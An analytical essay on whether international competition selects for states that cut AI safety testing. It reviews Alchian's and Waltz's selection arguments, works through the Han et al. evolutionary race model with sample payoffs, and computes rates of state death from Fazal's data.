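# State death and selection: does competition force states to cut AI safety?

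## The argument that competition removes cautious states

States compete over artificial intelligence (AI) because they expect it to bring wealth and military power. According to one common argument, states that take the time to make AI safe fall behind careless ones and eventually disappear, leaving only careless states even if no government wanted that outcome. Economists took this reasoning from evolutionary biology and applied it to firms. It is doubtful that it also applies to states, because states disappear far less often than firms do, and conquest has ended hardly any since 1945.

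The behaviour at issue is safety-cutting: skipping or shortening tests, safeguards or human checks in order to build or field a technology sooner. Suppose an army has bought software that picks out enemy vehicles in drone video. It works well on clear desert footage. The test plan still calls for trials in snow and smoke, with decoys on the ground and civilian lorries mixed into the traffic, and these will take another nine months. One army waits. Its rival sends the same software to the front now and accepts that it may sometimes mark a bus as a troop carrier. The rival has a targeting system nine months early, along with an error rate that nobody has measured. A state that pays the cost of safety and accepts being slower is a cautious state, and one that cuts safety for speed is a reckless state. (Recklessness in this sense has nothing to do with starting wars. A state can be peaceful abroad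 and careless in its laboratories.)

At least one government reasons openly in these terms. In a January memorandum from the US Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people intend it to do. He listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding, asked for the newest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release, and created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with power to waive any requirement not set by statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying that such barriers now count as "operational risks". A presidential memorandum followed in June, and Small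 Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first.

Orders to hurry are weak evidence of how much testing anyone has dropped, and the board cannot waive what the law requires. The orders are better evidence of what officials believe. They also come from a state that sees itself as ahead. Hegseth writes about building on a lead and keeping "dominance", and he never suggests in the memorandum that the United States would cease to exist if it came second.

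### The premises

Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Cutting safety makes development faster.
2. Being faster gives a player an advantage over its rivals.
3. Players that fall behind disappear, and others take their place.
4. This happens fast enough to matter.

So the players that survive are reckless, whatever anyone wanted.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) claims, with little hedging, that building artificial general intelligence, AI that performs most mental tasks at least as well as the most capable people, is both faster and easier without regard for safety. The link between carelessness and speed is looser in some settings. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which cites the evolutionary race model of Han and colleagues among other work, cautions that competition does not always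 reduce safety, because legal liability, coordination and the value of a reliable product can all encourage safety. For example, if soldiers see the targeting software mark a bus, they may switch it off, and their army then gains nothing from having hurried.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that countries relying on people for defence, economic development or regulation could fall well behind countries willing to hand more power to AI systems. The size of the advantage from moving faster is uncertain. Rendall and colleagues take seriously the possibility of a lead large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else, but they also report doubts. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against a superintelligent opponent, and other analysts expect espionage to erase any lead quickly.

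Still, both claims are plausible enough to grant for the sake of argument, and they hold about as well for states as for companies. The dispute over states is about the other two claims, that laggards disappear and that they disappear quickly enough to affect which kinds of states remain.

Much of the problem with this argument is that "outcompeted" is ambiguous when applied to states. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) tells a story, which it presents as speculative, where companies and countries hand more and more decisions to AI, and those that resist the trend "will simply be outcompeted". An outcompeted company loses customers and runs out of money, then closes or is bought by a rival. For a country, the word could mean conquest or just a smaller share of world trade. Rendall and colleagues say more mildly that states that do not put power first are likely to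 lose influence. But a state that has lost influence still has a government, an army and an AI policy, and it can stay cautious for as long as its people tolerate the consequences.

Even accounts of competition between companies often don't involve any company failing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes one company cutting its safety testing to release a product sooner, and the others feeling pressure to match it. None goes bankrupt, but all of them end up investing less in safety than they would like, in roughly the same relative positions as before. Whatever force this example has comes from what managers expect to happen if they don't cut testing too.

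A related argument also doesn't depend on states disappearing. Rendall and colleagues warn that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome for everyone, since a single project that builds a superintelligent system and fails to control it could be catastrophic. This could be true even if most states were cautious and caution was spreading. The evolutionary argument is about how the typical state will change, so it depends on a mechanism that acts on the whole population of states.

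### Selection by death and selection by imitation

The argument relies on selection, in which a behaviour becomes more common because those who show it survive or grow better than others, or attract more imitators. Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970) reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles: individuals differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in these rates. Hendrycks restates the principles as variation, retention and differential fitness, so that they fit things without parents.

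States meet all three conditions, at least in theory. Variation exists if some governments demand more testing than others. Retention exists if a government's safety policy this year resembles last year's, which bureaucracies more or less guarantee. Whether states also differ in success depends on what counts as success. A firm or an animal succeeds first of all by continuing to exist, but a state could do well or badly by many measures without its existence ever being in question.

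Hendrycks stresses that retention does not require reproduction. Later behaviour only has to resemble earlier behaviour, and imitation can produce that resemblance. Caution could therefore become rare in two ways. Selection by death works only by removing players and replacing them with others. Under imitation, all the players survive, but some switch to the behaviour of those who appear to be doing better.

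Suppose five of ten states are cautious. If reckless neighbours absorb three of the cautious states, two of the remaining seven are cautious, and the cautious share falls from 50 per cent to about 29 per cent. If three cautious governments instead copy their reckless rivals, all ten states survive, but the cautious share falls further, to 20 per cent.

Hendrycks rests the extension of Darwinism beyond biology on the Price equation, a formula for how the average of any trait changes from one period to the next. It makes the difference between the two routes exact. Write z = 1 for a cautious state and z = 0 for a reckless one, let w be the number of successors a state has in the next period, and let W be the average of w. Then

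change in the cautious share = Cov(w, z)/W + E(w × Δz)/W

where Cov is the covariance between success and caution, E is an average over all the original states, and Δz is the change in a state's own behaviour. Count each surviving state as its own single successor. In the conquest example three cautious states have w = 0 and nobody changes behaviour, so the second term is zero and the first is −0.15/0.7, or about −0.21. In the copying example every state has w = 1, the first term vanishes, and the second is −0.3. (One can also credit each converted state to the rival it copied. The −0.3 then moves into the first term, and this is the sense in which imitation is a kind of selection.)

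The arithmetic leaves out how much choice a state has under each route. A conquered state has no say in whether its caution survives. A government that copies a reckless rival, perhaps under heavy pressure, could have decided otherwise, and it could also sign an agreement with the rival that changes the terms on which both decide. The words "whatever anyone wanted" in the conclusion are therefore much easier to defend if selection works by state death than if it works by copying, which depends on a government's judgement.

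### From firms to states

The economist Armen Alchian gave the clearest account of how selection can work without anyone's judgement. Textbook economics in his day assumed that firms maximise profit. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) objected that this is no guide to action under uncertainty, because each choice has a range of possible outcomes. If one plan has a higher average return and another has a narrower range of returns, neither can be called "the maximum". Alchian instead set motives aside and looked at results. Firms that actually make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whether the profit came from foresight or luck.

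Alchian imagines travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where travellers will still be moving later, though none of them planned anything. If the petrol moves to a different road, the pattern of traffic changes even though no traveller has changed course. He makes the same point about wages. Suppose wages rise and every businessman says that he does not adjust his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour relative to capital now have lower costs and a better chance of survival, so the average firm ends up using less labour anyway. The argument about cautious states depends on this pure form of selection by death, in which the population changes even though none of its members do.

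Two remarks by the economist Alchian support the claim that caution loses, although he describes this only as a possibility and does not say how often it happens. The first is that a firm's actual competitors set the standard it must meet, just as the fastest runner wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf". A cautious player is therefore safe among other cautious players, but a single reckless entrant can endanger it. He also thought that greater uncertainty makes profits more likely to go to the "venturesome and lucky" at the expense of careful people who gather facts.

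Alchian also warned that survival can be a matter of luck, which people who borrow his idea tend to forget. If two million Parisians paired off to toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stopped as soon as their scores were level, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A long-lived firm may have survived by the same kind of luck, and Alchian says we can't infer anything from its survival until we know how many firms started. The warning applies more strongly to states, since there are only about two hundred, and more strongly still to the few that could build the most advanced AI.

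Alchian used the random model as a device and did not think that real firms behave like his travellers. He went on to add firms that copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as conventional mark-ups or accounting ratios. In his scheme, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profit to natural selection. Imitation spreads behaviour, but losses still eliminate firms. *One analogy can hide another* (2009) traces his interest in uncertainty to military systems analysis at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, so the theory of selection among firms owes something to planning for war.

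The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the comparison between firms and states famous in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that states live under anarchy, meaning that no government above them enforces rules or comes to their rescue. He likened this to a market, since both arise, without anyone designing them, from the actions of units looking after themselves. Both then constrain those units by rewarding some kinds of conduct and penalising others, whether or not the units understand what is happening.

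Waltz explains on page 92 that "the structure selects" means simply that those who follow accepted and successful practices more often rise to the top and are likelier to stay there. The phrase sounds like Alchian, and readers have often taken it to mean that unfit states die out, but Waltz's explanation is about rank. A state can fail to rise, or fall from first place to fifth, without being in danger of ceasing to exist.

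Three pages later, Waltz denies that states die the way firms do. He cites their durability as a reason to treat them as the basic units of world politics: "Few states die; many firms do." He then picks six states, including both superpowers and Uganda, and five companies, including IBM and the tractor maker Massey-Ferguson, and asks which group is likelier to be around in a hundred years. "I would bet on the states, perhaps even on Uganda." Sachs, in *Back in the U.S.S.R*, quotes the passage with some amusement, since the Soviet Union collapsed twelve years after Waltz wrote it and IBM was still doing well. Massey-Ferguson is no longer an independent company either; the American firm AGCO bought it in 1994. One loss on each side is a worse result for the states than Waltz expected, but his list isn't a fair sample, because all five companies were industrial giants and most firms are small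 and short-lived. The Soviet Union also broke up without being conquered by a rival.

So the best-known comparison of states with firms comes from someone who thought the two differ on the point the evolutionary argument depends on. J. C. Sharman, another political scientist, has since attacked the selection claim for states more directly. Alchian's example had thousands of travellers, and those who made a mistake ran out of petrol. Rendall and colleagues put only two states at the front of AI development, the United States and China, and both have nuclear weapons. If states hardly ever die, it is unclear what would force them to be reckless.

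## How an evolutionary model of an AI race works

The evolutionary models of AI races don't require states to die. They go back to a model in *To Regulate or Not*, by Han, Pereira and colleagues, which appeared as a preprint in 2019 and in a journal in 2020. In this model, players race each other, compare results and sometimes copy one another. For a wide range of settings, they all end up cutting safety, even though all of them would have done better by keeping it.

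The method comes from evolutionary game theory, which the biologist John Maynard Smith and George Price began in 1973 with a study of fights between animals. Ordinary game theory is used to find the choice a clever player would make. In the evolutionary version, each player is given a strategy, and strategies that do well against the others become more common.

### The rules of the race

Players in the model compete for supremacy in some area of AI. A player that takes all safety precautions needs W rounds of development to achieve it. In every round, the players share a market benefit b in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a much larger prize B, and players who finish together split the prize.

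A safe player pays a cost c in each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe player pays nothing and moves at a higher speed s, so it finishes in W/s rounds. ("Safe" and "unsafe" are the model's words for the behaviour of cautious and reckless states.)

A player that cuts safety runs two risks. It may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability of this is p_r for a player that is unsafe in every round and half that for a player that is unsafe half the time. In each round, others may also find out about the unsafe work, with some probability, and refuse to use the product, so the player loses that round's benefit. A player that is found out keeps its place in the race and can still win B.

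Han and colleagues allow three strategies. A player can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be conditionally safe, which means it starts safe and then copies its rival's move from the previous round.

### A short race

Han and colleagues use B = 10,000, b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5 in most of their examples. The example here also assumes that the race lasts W = 100 rounds and that the probability of a setback is 0.6. The prize B is then worth 100 per round and the market benefit b only 4, so a rough calculation can ignore b and c.

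Two safe players finish together after 100 rounds and get 5,000 each, or 50 per round. An unsafe player facing a safe one finishes in about 67 rounds and takes the whole 10,000, or 150 per round, while the safe player gets nothing. The unsafe player has only a 40 per cent chance of keeping this, so on average it gets 60 per round. Two unsafe players tie and would each get 75 per round, but the risk of a setback reduces their average to 30.

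| Average payoff per round | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe player | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe player | 60 | 30 |

Restoring the small terms, with a discovery probability of 0.5, hardly changes the picture: the four payoffs become about 51, 2, 60 and 31.

A player gets more by being unsafe, whether the rival is safe (60 instead of 50) or unsafe (30 instead of 0). But if both are unsafe, they get 30 each, when they could have had 50 each by both being safe. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a game where individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off.

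How far this depends on p_r = 0.6 is easy to work out. Everyone is better off in an all-safe population than in an all-unsafe one if

B/2W > (1 − p_r) × sB/2W

B and W cancel, which leaves p_r > 1 − 1/s. With s = 1.5 the threshold is 0.33. If the probability of a setback is lower than that, the gain in speed is worth the risk even for the group.

Whether safety also spreads is a separate question. Han and colleagues answer it with a test called risk dominance. Imagine a large population that is half safe and half unsafe, so that everyone meets both kinds equally often. The strategy that earns more there is the one more likely to take over from the other. Safe players earn more if

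B/2W + 0 > (1 − p_r) × (sB/W + sB/2W)

The bracket on the right equals 3sB/2W, because an unsafe player takes the full prize from a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, while a safe player never gets more than half. The condition becomes p_r > 1 − 1/(3s), which is p_r > 0.78 when s = 1.5. In the example with p_r = 0.6, the safe side of the comparison is 50 and the unsafe side is 90.

Everyone is better off with safety once the probability of a setback passes 0.33, but safety doesn't spread until that probability reaches 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range in between the dilemma zone. Below it is the innovation zone, where players cut safety and benefit from doing so. Above it is the compliance zone, where the danger of a setback is enough to make players choose safety without a regulator. The dilemma zone widens with more competitors, because a larger group is more likely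 to include at least one unsafe team that takes everything. With five teams in each race, its upper edge rises to 0.94 while its lower edge stays at 0.33.

Conditional safety sustains cooperation in many repeated games but does almost nothing to sustain it in a short race. The conditionally safe player falls half a step behind in the first round. After that, both players move at the same speed, so the unsafe player stays ahead and takes the whole prize.

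One assumption that matters a good deal for states is that the model averages payoffs per round, so winning a prize in 67 rounds counts for about 50% more than winning it in 100. That makes sense for a company that can go straight on to its next product. If a state can win supremacy only once, total payoffs seem the better measure. In the example, these are 5,000 for each of two safe players, 2,000 for each of two unsafe players, and 4,000 for an unsafe player against a safe one, who gets 0. A player facing a safe rival would therefore do better by staying safe. Two cautious states that trusted each other would have no reason to cut safety, although unsafe behaviour would still pass the risk-dominance test until p_r reached two thirds.

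The other assumption is that nobody can end up with much less than zero. Han and colleagues test a version where a setback also hits the unsafe player's rivals, who lose some or all of their payoff. In short races this makes little difference, since a safe player who has lost to an unsafe one has almost nothing left to lose. But this also means the model can't represent the kind of disaster that worries people most about advanced AI, because an accident that destroyed both countries would count as no worse for the cautious one than coming second.

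### Why long races favour safety

If the race lasts a million rounds and the prize stays at 10,000, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, and players' payoffs come mainly from the market benefit. With a setback probability of 0.6 and a discovery probability of 0.1, being safe is now the better choice against either kind of rival. Against a safe rival, a safe player gets about 1.00 per round and an unsafe player gets about 0.86. Against an unsafe rival, a safe player gets about 0.84 and an unsafe player gets about 0.79.

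Speed matters less here because the players share a market instead of competing for a prize. In the short race, an unsafe player who avoids a setback earns three times as much against a safe rival as a safe player would. Its chance of avoiding a setback is 40 per cent, so on average it still earns 1.2 times as much. In the long race, an unsafe player who avoids a setback earns only about 2.2 times as much, which averages out to about 0.9 times what a safe player would earn. The safe player also keeps a share of the market when its rival is faster, so it loses little by being the only cautious player. At these settings, safe play becomes risk-dominant once the race is longer than about 22,000 rounds.

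Han and colleagues find that long races can even produce too much caution, with players staying safe although all of them would earn more by taking risks. Part of this result comes from a questionable detail in the payoff formula. A conditionally safe player that meets an unsafe one acts unsafely from the second round on, but the formula leaves out its risk of a setback. If unsafe behaviour is never discovered, conditional safety beats it once p_r exceeds 0.25, whereas the group is better off safe only above 0.5. Including the missing risk would raise the first threshold to 0.5, and the excess caution would vanish in that comparison.

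The model's implications for states depend heavily on whether AI power arrives as one large prize within a few years or as a long stream of economic and military benefits. The model specifies neither this nor the length of a round.

### The copying rule

So far the calculation has only compared payoffs. To turn payoffs into a change of behaviour, Han and colleagues take a population of Z = 100 players who all meet each other. From time to time one player compares its average payoff with that of another and copies the other's strategy with probability

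1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap))

where the gap is the other player's payoff minus its own. Selection strength, β, determines how much the gap matters. If β is zero, the player tosses a coin. If β is very large, it always copies a player who is doing better and never copies one who is doing worse.

Suppose half of the 100 players are safe and p_r is 0.6. Safe players then average about 25 per round and unsafe players about 45, a gap of 20. With β = 0.1, a safe player that compares itself with an unsafe one copies it 88 per cent of the time, while an unsafe player copies a safe one 12 per cent of the time. With β = 0.01, the figures are 55 and 45 per cent, which would be hard to distinguish from chance if you watched only a few players.

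Even the smaller bias accumulates as players repeatedly review their strategies. If one unsafe player starts among 99 safe ones, and we again leave out the small terms, the unsafe strategy takes over the whole population about 65 per cent of the time at β = 0.1 and about 11 per cent of the time at β = 0.01. If payoffs made no difference, it would take over 1 per cent of the time. If every player reviews its strategy once a year, then, ignoring chance, the unsafe share grows from 1 to 99 per cent in about 14 years at β = 0.1 and about 110 years at β = 0.01.

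Imitation can't bring back a strategy that nobody uses any more, as Han, Pereira and colleagues point out in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. The model therefore lets players occasionally try a strategy at random, and its main output is the share of time the population spends with each strategy in the long run. In the example, a population with only safe and unsafe strategies spends 88 per cent of its time unsafe even if β is as low as 0.001, and practically all of its time unsafe if β is 0.01. With a hundred players, even weak selection is enough to determine which strategy the population mostly uses in the long run, though it may take a very long time to get there.

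A value of β can be interpreted only alongside the scale of the payoffs, and nobody has measured β for states. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) came closest to measuring it by fitting a later version of the model to the choices of 338 people playing a race game online. At their standard setting of β = 2, a player would almost certainly copy someone who was ten points ahead. The best fit was β = 0.01, which lowers that probability to 52.5 per cent, together with a higher rate of random exploration. They adjusted two parameters to match results from three versions of the game, so the exact number deserves little weight, but the fit suggests that people's choices are much noisier than the standard setting implies.

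### What the model removes

The population stays at 100 players. A safe player that loses a race gets a payoff near zero, which only makes it more likely to copy others and less likely to be copied. It enters the next race at full strength. As in the earlier example of copying, the mix of strategies changes only because players switch strategies.

In the model of Han and colleagues, a strategy can disappear while every player survives. All 100 players could become reckless without any of them going bankrupt or losing a war. The rarity of state death therefore doesn't refute the model. It counts only against the reading in which cautious players die and reckless ones replace them.

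A step in which one safe player turns unsafe could represent a government dropping a testing requirement, or a neighbour conquering a cautious state and replacing it with a reckless one. The equations would be the same, but in the second case β would measure how strongly payoffs determine which states are destroyed. The steps would also come at a very different pace. A government can review its testing rules every year, so 14 or even 110 reviews are imaginable, but if each step requires a conquest, the pace depends on how often states die.

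The imitation reading avoids this problem, but it makes each step a government's decision, and the model includes very little about how governments decide. *IAEA Solution* (2022), a draft paper on cooperation in technology races, objects in a footnote that this framework "does not model the actors' strategic choices". A player in the model looks at how others have done and may copy them. It never considers how its rival will respond, and it can't propose a deal. Foreign ministries spend much of their time doing both, so a result about players without foresight may not apply to governments.

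### Populations, generations and copying among great powers

The words "population", "generation" and "copying" have clear meanings when applied to a hundred software companies that release products every year, but it is much harder to say what they refer to when applied to a few great powers.

Most states aren't trying to build the most advanced AI. If only the United States and China are in the race, Z is 2, and the 0.78 threshold no longer applies because it depends on a large population. Chance also matters more. In a large population, cautious players often meet each other and do well, so others can see that mutual caution yields a payoff of 50. With two players, a cautious state can compare itself with a reckless one only when the reckless one has just beaten it. The cautious state then has nothing, while the reckless one has a positive payoff on average as long as a setback isn't certain.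 The copying rule therefore favours recklessness even when p_r is 0.9, a value at which safety would spread among a hundred players.

The population could instead be the laboratories, military programmes and contractors inside each state. There would be enough of them, and some do close. But their survival would depend on which projects the government chose to pay for, and a government that wanted caution could fund the cautious ones.

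The model's idea of a generation is hard to apply to states because players learn from races that have already finished. States might well run many races in narrow fields. According to The Conversation's *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, there are hundreds of separate AI races, some between private companies and others between countries. A state that came second in drone navigation could apply the lesson to satellite imaging a few years later. But most people who worry about states have in mind a race to AI that can do nearly everything, and that race may happen only once. Han and colleagues treat such a goal as reachable in a single race and acknowledge that this is a limitation, since it would really require solving many problems on different timescales. If the first such race settles who dominates, the losers will have no second race in which to copy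 the winner.

Of the three, copying raises the most difficult question, because the copier needs information that a government may not have. Players in the model compare average payoffs, but a government watching a rival sees only one outcome. With p_r = 0.6, a reckless player that wins a race suffers a setback three times out of five, so someone who watched a single race would probably see recklessness fail. The advantage of 60 over 50 shows up only over many races. The government would also have to know how much testing its rival had skipped, which neither armies nor AI laboratories publish. A state could easily copy a rival's recklessness because it believed a rumour, or miss it because the rival kept it secret. The copying rule accounts for these mistakes only as part of the general noise that a low β represents.

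States may still imitate each other, and governments do study each other's weapons and laws. But the model assumes copying, and historical evidence is needed to establish how often states copy a careless rival.

### Firms and states as one kind of player

The papers that build on this model rarely address whether its players are firms or states. The 2019 preprint opens with competition between "businesses, nations and regions" and then refers to participants and teams. It justifies the conditional strategy by saying that "competing countries or companies" might cut corners to avoid falling behind, citing a Reuters article on whether China and Russia were winning the AI arms race. Han, Santos and colleagues are more explicit in a short 2021 conference paper, *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development*, where they put all development teams into one population and give "AI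 companies, nations" as examples. In their policy lessons, however, they refer to companies winning by ignoring safety and recommend that companies be free to sign binding safety agreements. In *Evolutionary game theory*, an overview of his research, Han (2023) also puts companies and nations together, in a population of 100 teams.

Whether this matters depends on the parameter. Cutting tests could save an army time, much as it does a company, so s can probably stand for both. Being found out has different consequences for a state. A company that hides unsafe work can lose its customers or face a regulator, but a state may be the only customer for its own military AI and has no regulator above it.

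Han and colleagues come close to addressing this difference in their paper on incentives. They begin with treaties on climate, timber and fisheries, which are difficult or even impossible to enforce because the parties are sovereign. They then model teams that can punish each other. A safe team slows its unsafe rival in the next round, and itself by the same amount. If the punishment is severe enough to stop both teams, safety passes the risk-dominance test throughout the dilemma zone. Their examples of punishment include reporting misconduct to the authorities and refusing to share knowledge with the offender. States can refuse to share knowledge, but no authority exists that could stop a great power's programme if another state reported it.

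Other extensions change who meets whom, or add new kinds of player. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) studies how population structure affects a race between development teams, whereas in the original model every team met every other. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) has three populations (users, AI creators and regulators) and finds that users can come to trust AI if governments reward regulators who do their job well. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who investigate developers, and *Trust or Check?* (2026) models how closely users monitor the systems they rely on. In these models a government may supervise the race, but it is never a competitor that might cut safety itself. They therefore describe firms under a state and are of little use for understanding states under anarchy.

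In the newest version of the race, each participant again plays a company, although Fernández Domingos and Han write in their opening lines that "firms, laboratories, or states" may benefit from being first. Their payoffs for a single round are those of the 2019 model with no chance of discovery. They add a fourth strategy, which starts unsafe and then copies its rival. In their standard setting, always cutting safety does best when the maximum risk of a setback is 10 per cent, the new strategy does best at 60 per cent, and conditional safety does best at 90 per cent.

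*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses the same kind of model as a benchmark for language models. The evolutionary calculation predicts unsafe play 99.2 per cent of the time at low risk, 98.0 per cent at medium risk and 1.9 per cent at high risk. When a version of the language model Qwen played the race, described to it as a contest over technology, it never chose the unsafe option at any risk level. The paper doesn't count this as a failed prediction, because the evolutionary model describes how common strategies become under selection, while the experiment records individual decisions. For the same reason, even if the model were right about a population of a hundred, it wouldn't predict what Washington or Beijing will decide next year.

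Some other work on AI races does specify whether the players are companies or states. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on role-playing exercises, distinguishes races between companies, between state-backed companies, and directly between states. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models two states instead of a population, and each state decides how far to cut corners on a technology that could harm them both.

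## How often states die

Scholars of international politics had long assumed that states want survival above all, but Fazal (2004) pointed out in *State Death in the International System* that none of them had systematically studied how often states fail to survive. She counted state deaths and extended the count in a 2007 book. Many states died between 1816 and 1945, but she found that violent state death "virtually ceases" after that. How low the rate is today depends a good deal on how one defines state death.

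### What has to end for a state to die

*The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal 2022) defines state death as "a state's formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state". It can happen by invasion or by agreement, and some dead states come back. Because the loss must be formal, Hungary didn't die when the Soviet Union invaded it in 1956. The Soviet Union installed a friendlier government in Budapest but claimed no Hungarian territory, and Hungary kept its foreign ministry and its seat at the United Nations, though it had little freedom in using them. Vietnam treated Cambodia in much the same way in 1978.

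South Vietnam is the clearest case of state death since 1945. North Vietnamese troops took Saigon in April 1975, and in 1976 the North merged the two halves of the country. The South's government, its border with the North and the state itself all ended, and none has been restored.

Kuwait suffered a violent state death in August 1990, when Iraq invaded and declared it an Iraqi province, but it was quickly restored. A coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out about seven months later, and the same ruling family returned to power within the same borders.

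The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 to remove Saddam Hussein and did not want Iraqi land, so the country's borders did not change. Fazal still counts this occupation, and the one in Afghanistan, as violent state deaths, because foreigners temporarily held the authority that a state normally keeps for itself. In Iraq they held it until June 2004, when the state revived without Saddam's government, which never returned.

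Germany and Japan in 1945 resemble Iraq more than they resemble South Vietnam. The Allies assumed supreme authority in Germany that June and declared that they were not annexing it. Germany lost its government, its control of foreign policy, and land in the east to Poland and the Soviet Union. Two German states replaced it in 1949. Japan kept its emperor and a cabinet, but an American commander had authority over both, and the country recovered its sovereignty only in 1952, without its empire. Both cases meet Fazal's definition. Both countries had been great powers a few years earlier, so great powers can die this way too.

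East Germany's death as a state was peaceful and permanent. Its elected parliament voted to join the Federal Republic, and on 3 October 1990 the country, its government and the border through Berlin ceased to exist.

The Soviet Union is the most awkward case. It broke into fifteen countries in 1991, which most people would call the end of a state, but no rival took over its foreign policy. Russia inherited its seat at the United Nations and its nuclear weapons. The Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership List Codebook* (2024), which sets out the list of states used in most quantitative research on war, treats Russia as the same state under a new abbreviation. On that view, the Soviet government and borders ended in 1991, but the state continued with less territory. The same list ends both West and East Germany on 2 October 1990, although the West German chancellor and constitution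 remained in place the next day. Any rule for classifying such cases will produce a few odd entries.

Ukraine has so far lost territory but not its statehood. In the E-International Relations interview *Tanisha Fazal* (2014), Fazal described Russia as "nibbling at parts of Ukraine". After the full invasion of 2022, she said that only the absorption of the whole country would end Ukraine as a state. A puppet government in Kyiv would be regime change, and the annexation of Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk would leave most of the country intact. According to *Holding the World Together?* (Schultz, 2025), the debate by 2025 was about whether Ukraine should give up land to end the war and who would guarantee its security afterwards.

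An argument about selection depends on whether a state's habits die with it. If Kuwait had had strict rules on testing military software in 1990, its ministers would have taken the rules into exile and brought them back. Iraq's rules would probably have gone with Saddam's government, even though the Iraqi state came back within fourteen months. A count of permanent deaths therefore leaves out some cases where outsiders replaced the policymakers, and a count of all violent deaths includes some where they didn't. Neither count includes Hungary in 1956, although Soviet troops changed its government.

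### Counting states

The number of deaths also depends on which political units count as states. For years before 1920, the Correlates of War Project counts a unit as a state only if it had more than 500,000 people and diplomatic missions from both Britain and France, each headed by at least a chargé d'affaires. From 1920, a state qualifies by joining the League of Nations or the United Nations, or by having 500,000 people and missions from any two major powers. The project excludes countries that met these criteria but didn't run their own foreign policy, such as India, which was a League member between the wars, and Manchukuo, the state that Japan set up in Manchuria.

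Critics call the early rule Eurocentric because it let two European governments decide which polities counted as states. *State Membership in the International System* describes how Fazal loosened the rule. She searched British and French archives for treaties of alliance, commerce or navigation, and added the polities that had signed one if they were large enough. The change matters in places such as India, where Britain made treaties with Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab that Indian rulers took as recognition. Britain never opened diplomatic missions in these kingdoms, and it went on to conquer them. The old rule could leave out such kingdoms, so their conquest would not count as state death.

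Even the wider list leaves out the indigenous nations of North America and Australia, and Fazal accepts that including them would make state death look much more frequent there, as Linda Kinstler (2026) reports in the Hebrew essay *איך מדינות מתות*.

When an invader drives a government abroad, the Correlates of War Project keeps the state on its list if the government can maintain at least 100,000 troops in active combat. Belgium met this threshold in the First World War and stayed on the list despite its occupation. In the Second World War, the Netherlands and Poland did not meet it, and France did so only in 1944, when its troops helped to free Paris. Some of the states counted as deaths before 1945 were therefore countries that Germany overran and that returned within about five years.

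Fazal's 2007 book, *State Death*, counts 66 deaths among 207 states by 2000, most of them violent, according to Kinstler. (Fazal's 2004 article used the original list, so people who quote it give smaller totals.) Fazal also notes in the book that nearly half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist. In her 2022 essay, she writes that about a quarter of states died violently, which would be roughly 50 of the 207, and that about half of those were later restored. That leaves about 25 states destroyed by force and never restored.

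### From counts to yearly rates

Raw counts of state deaths can mislead because there are many more states now than there used to be. Dividing deaths by state-years (one state-year is one state existing for one year) gives a fairer comparison.

Fazal says that between 1816 and 1945 there were about a third as many states as today, which is about 65, or 8,450 state-years over 130 years. According to the Belfer Center's *No More States*, the number of states has risen from about 50 to 200 since the Second World War. If the rise had been steady, the average would be 125, and the 80 years from 1946 to 2025 would contain 10,000 state-years. The true total is somewhat higher because many colonies became independent early in the period, so the postwar rates below are, if anything, slightly too high.

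The table includes the four postwar state deaths that Fazal's essay supports: South Vietnam, Kuwait, Afghanistan and Iraq. Of these states, only South Vietnam was never restored.

| | 1816–1945 | 1946–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State-years | 130 × 65 = 8,450 | 80 × 125 = 10,000 |
| Violent deaths | 50 / 8,450 = 0.6% a year | 4 / 10,000 = 0.04% a year |
| Violent deaths never reversed | 25 / 8,450 = 0.3% a year | 1 / 10,000 = 0.01% a year |

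Violent state death became about fifteen times rarer in the postwar period, and permanent violent state death about thirty times rarer. At postwar rates, there would be on average one violent death every 12 or 13 years among today's 200 or so states, and one permanent violent death every 50 years.

The figures in the left-hand column are rough. The 50 violent deaths include South Vietnam and Kuwait, though removing them hardly changes the rate. A larger problem is that Fazal's numbers aren't quite consistent. She also writes that a state disappeared every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, which implies only 43 deaths, including peaceful ones. If three quarters of those were violent, as in her totals, the rate was about 0.4 per cent a year rather than 0.6, which is still about ten times the rate after 1945.

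The right-hand column contains too few deaths to give a precise rate. If deaths were independent, one in 10,000 state-years would be compatible with a true rate as high as 0.06 per cent a year, or with one far below 0.01. But chance can't plausibly explain the difference between the columns. At the old rate of 0.6 per cent a year, about 60 states would have died violently since 1945.

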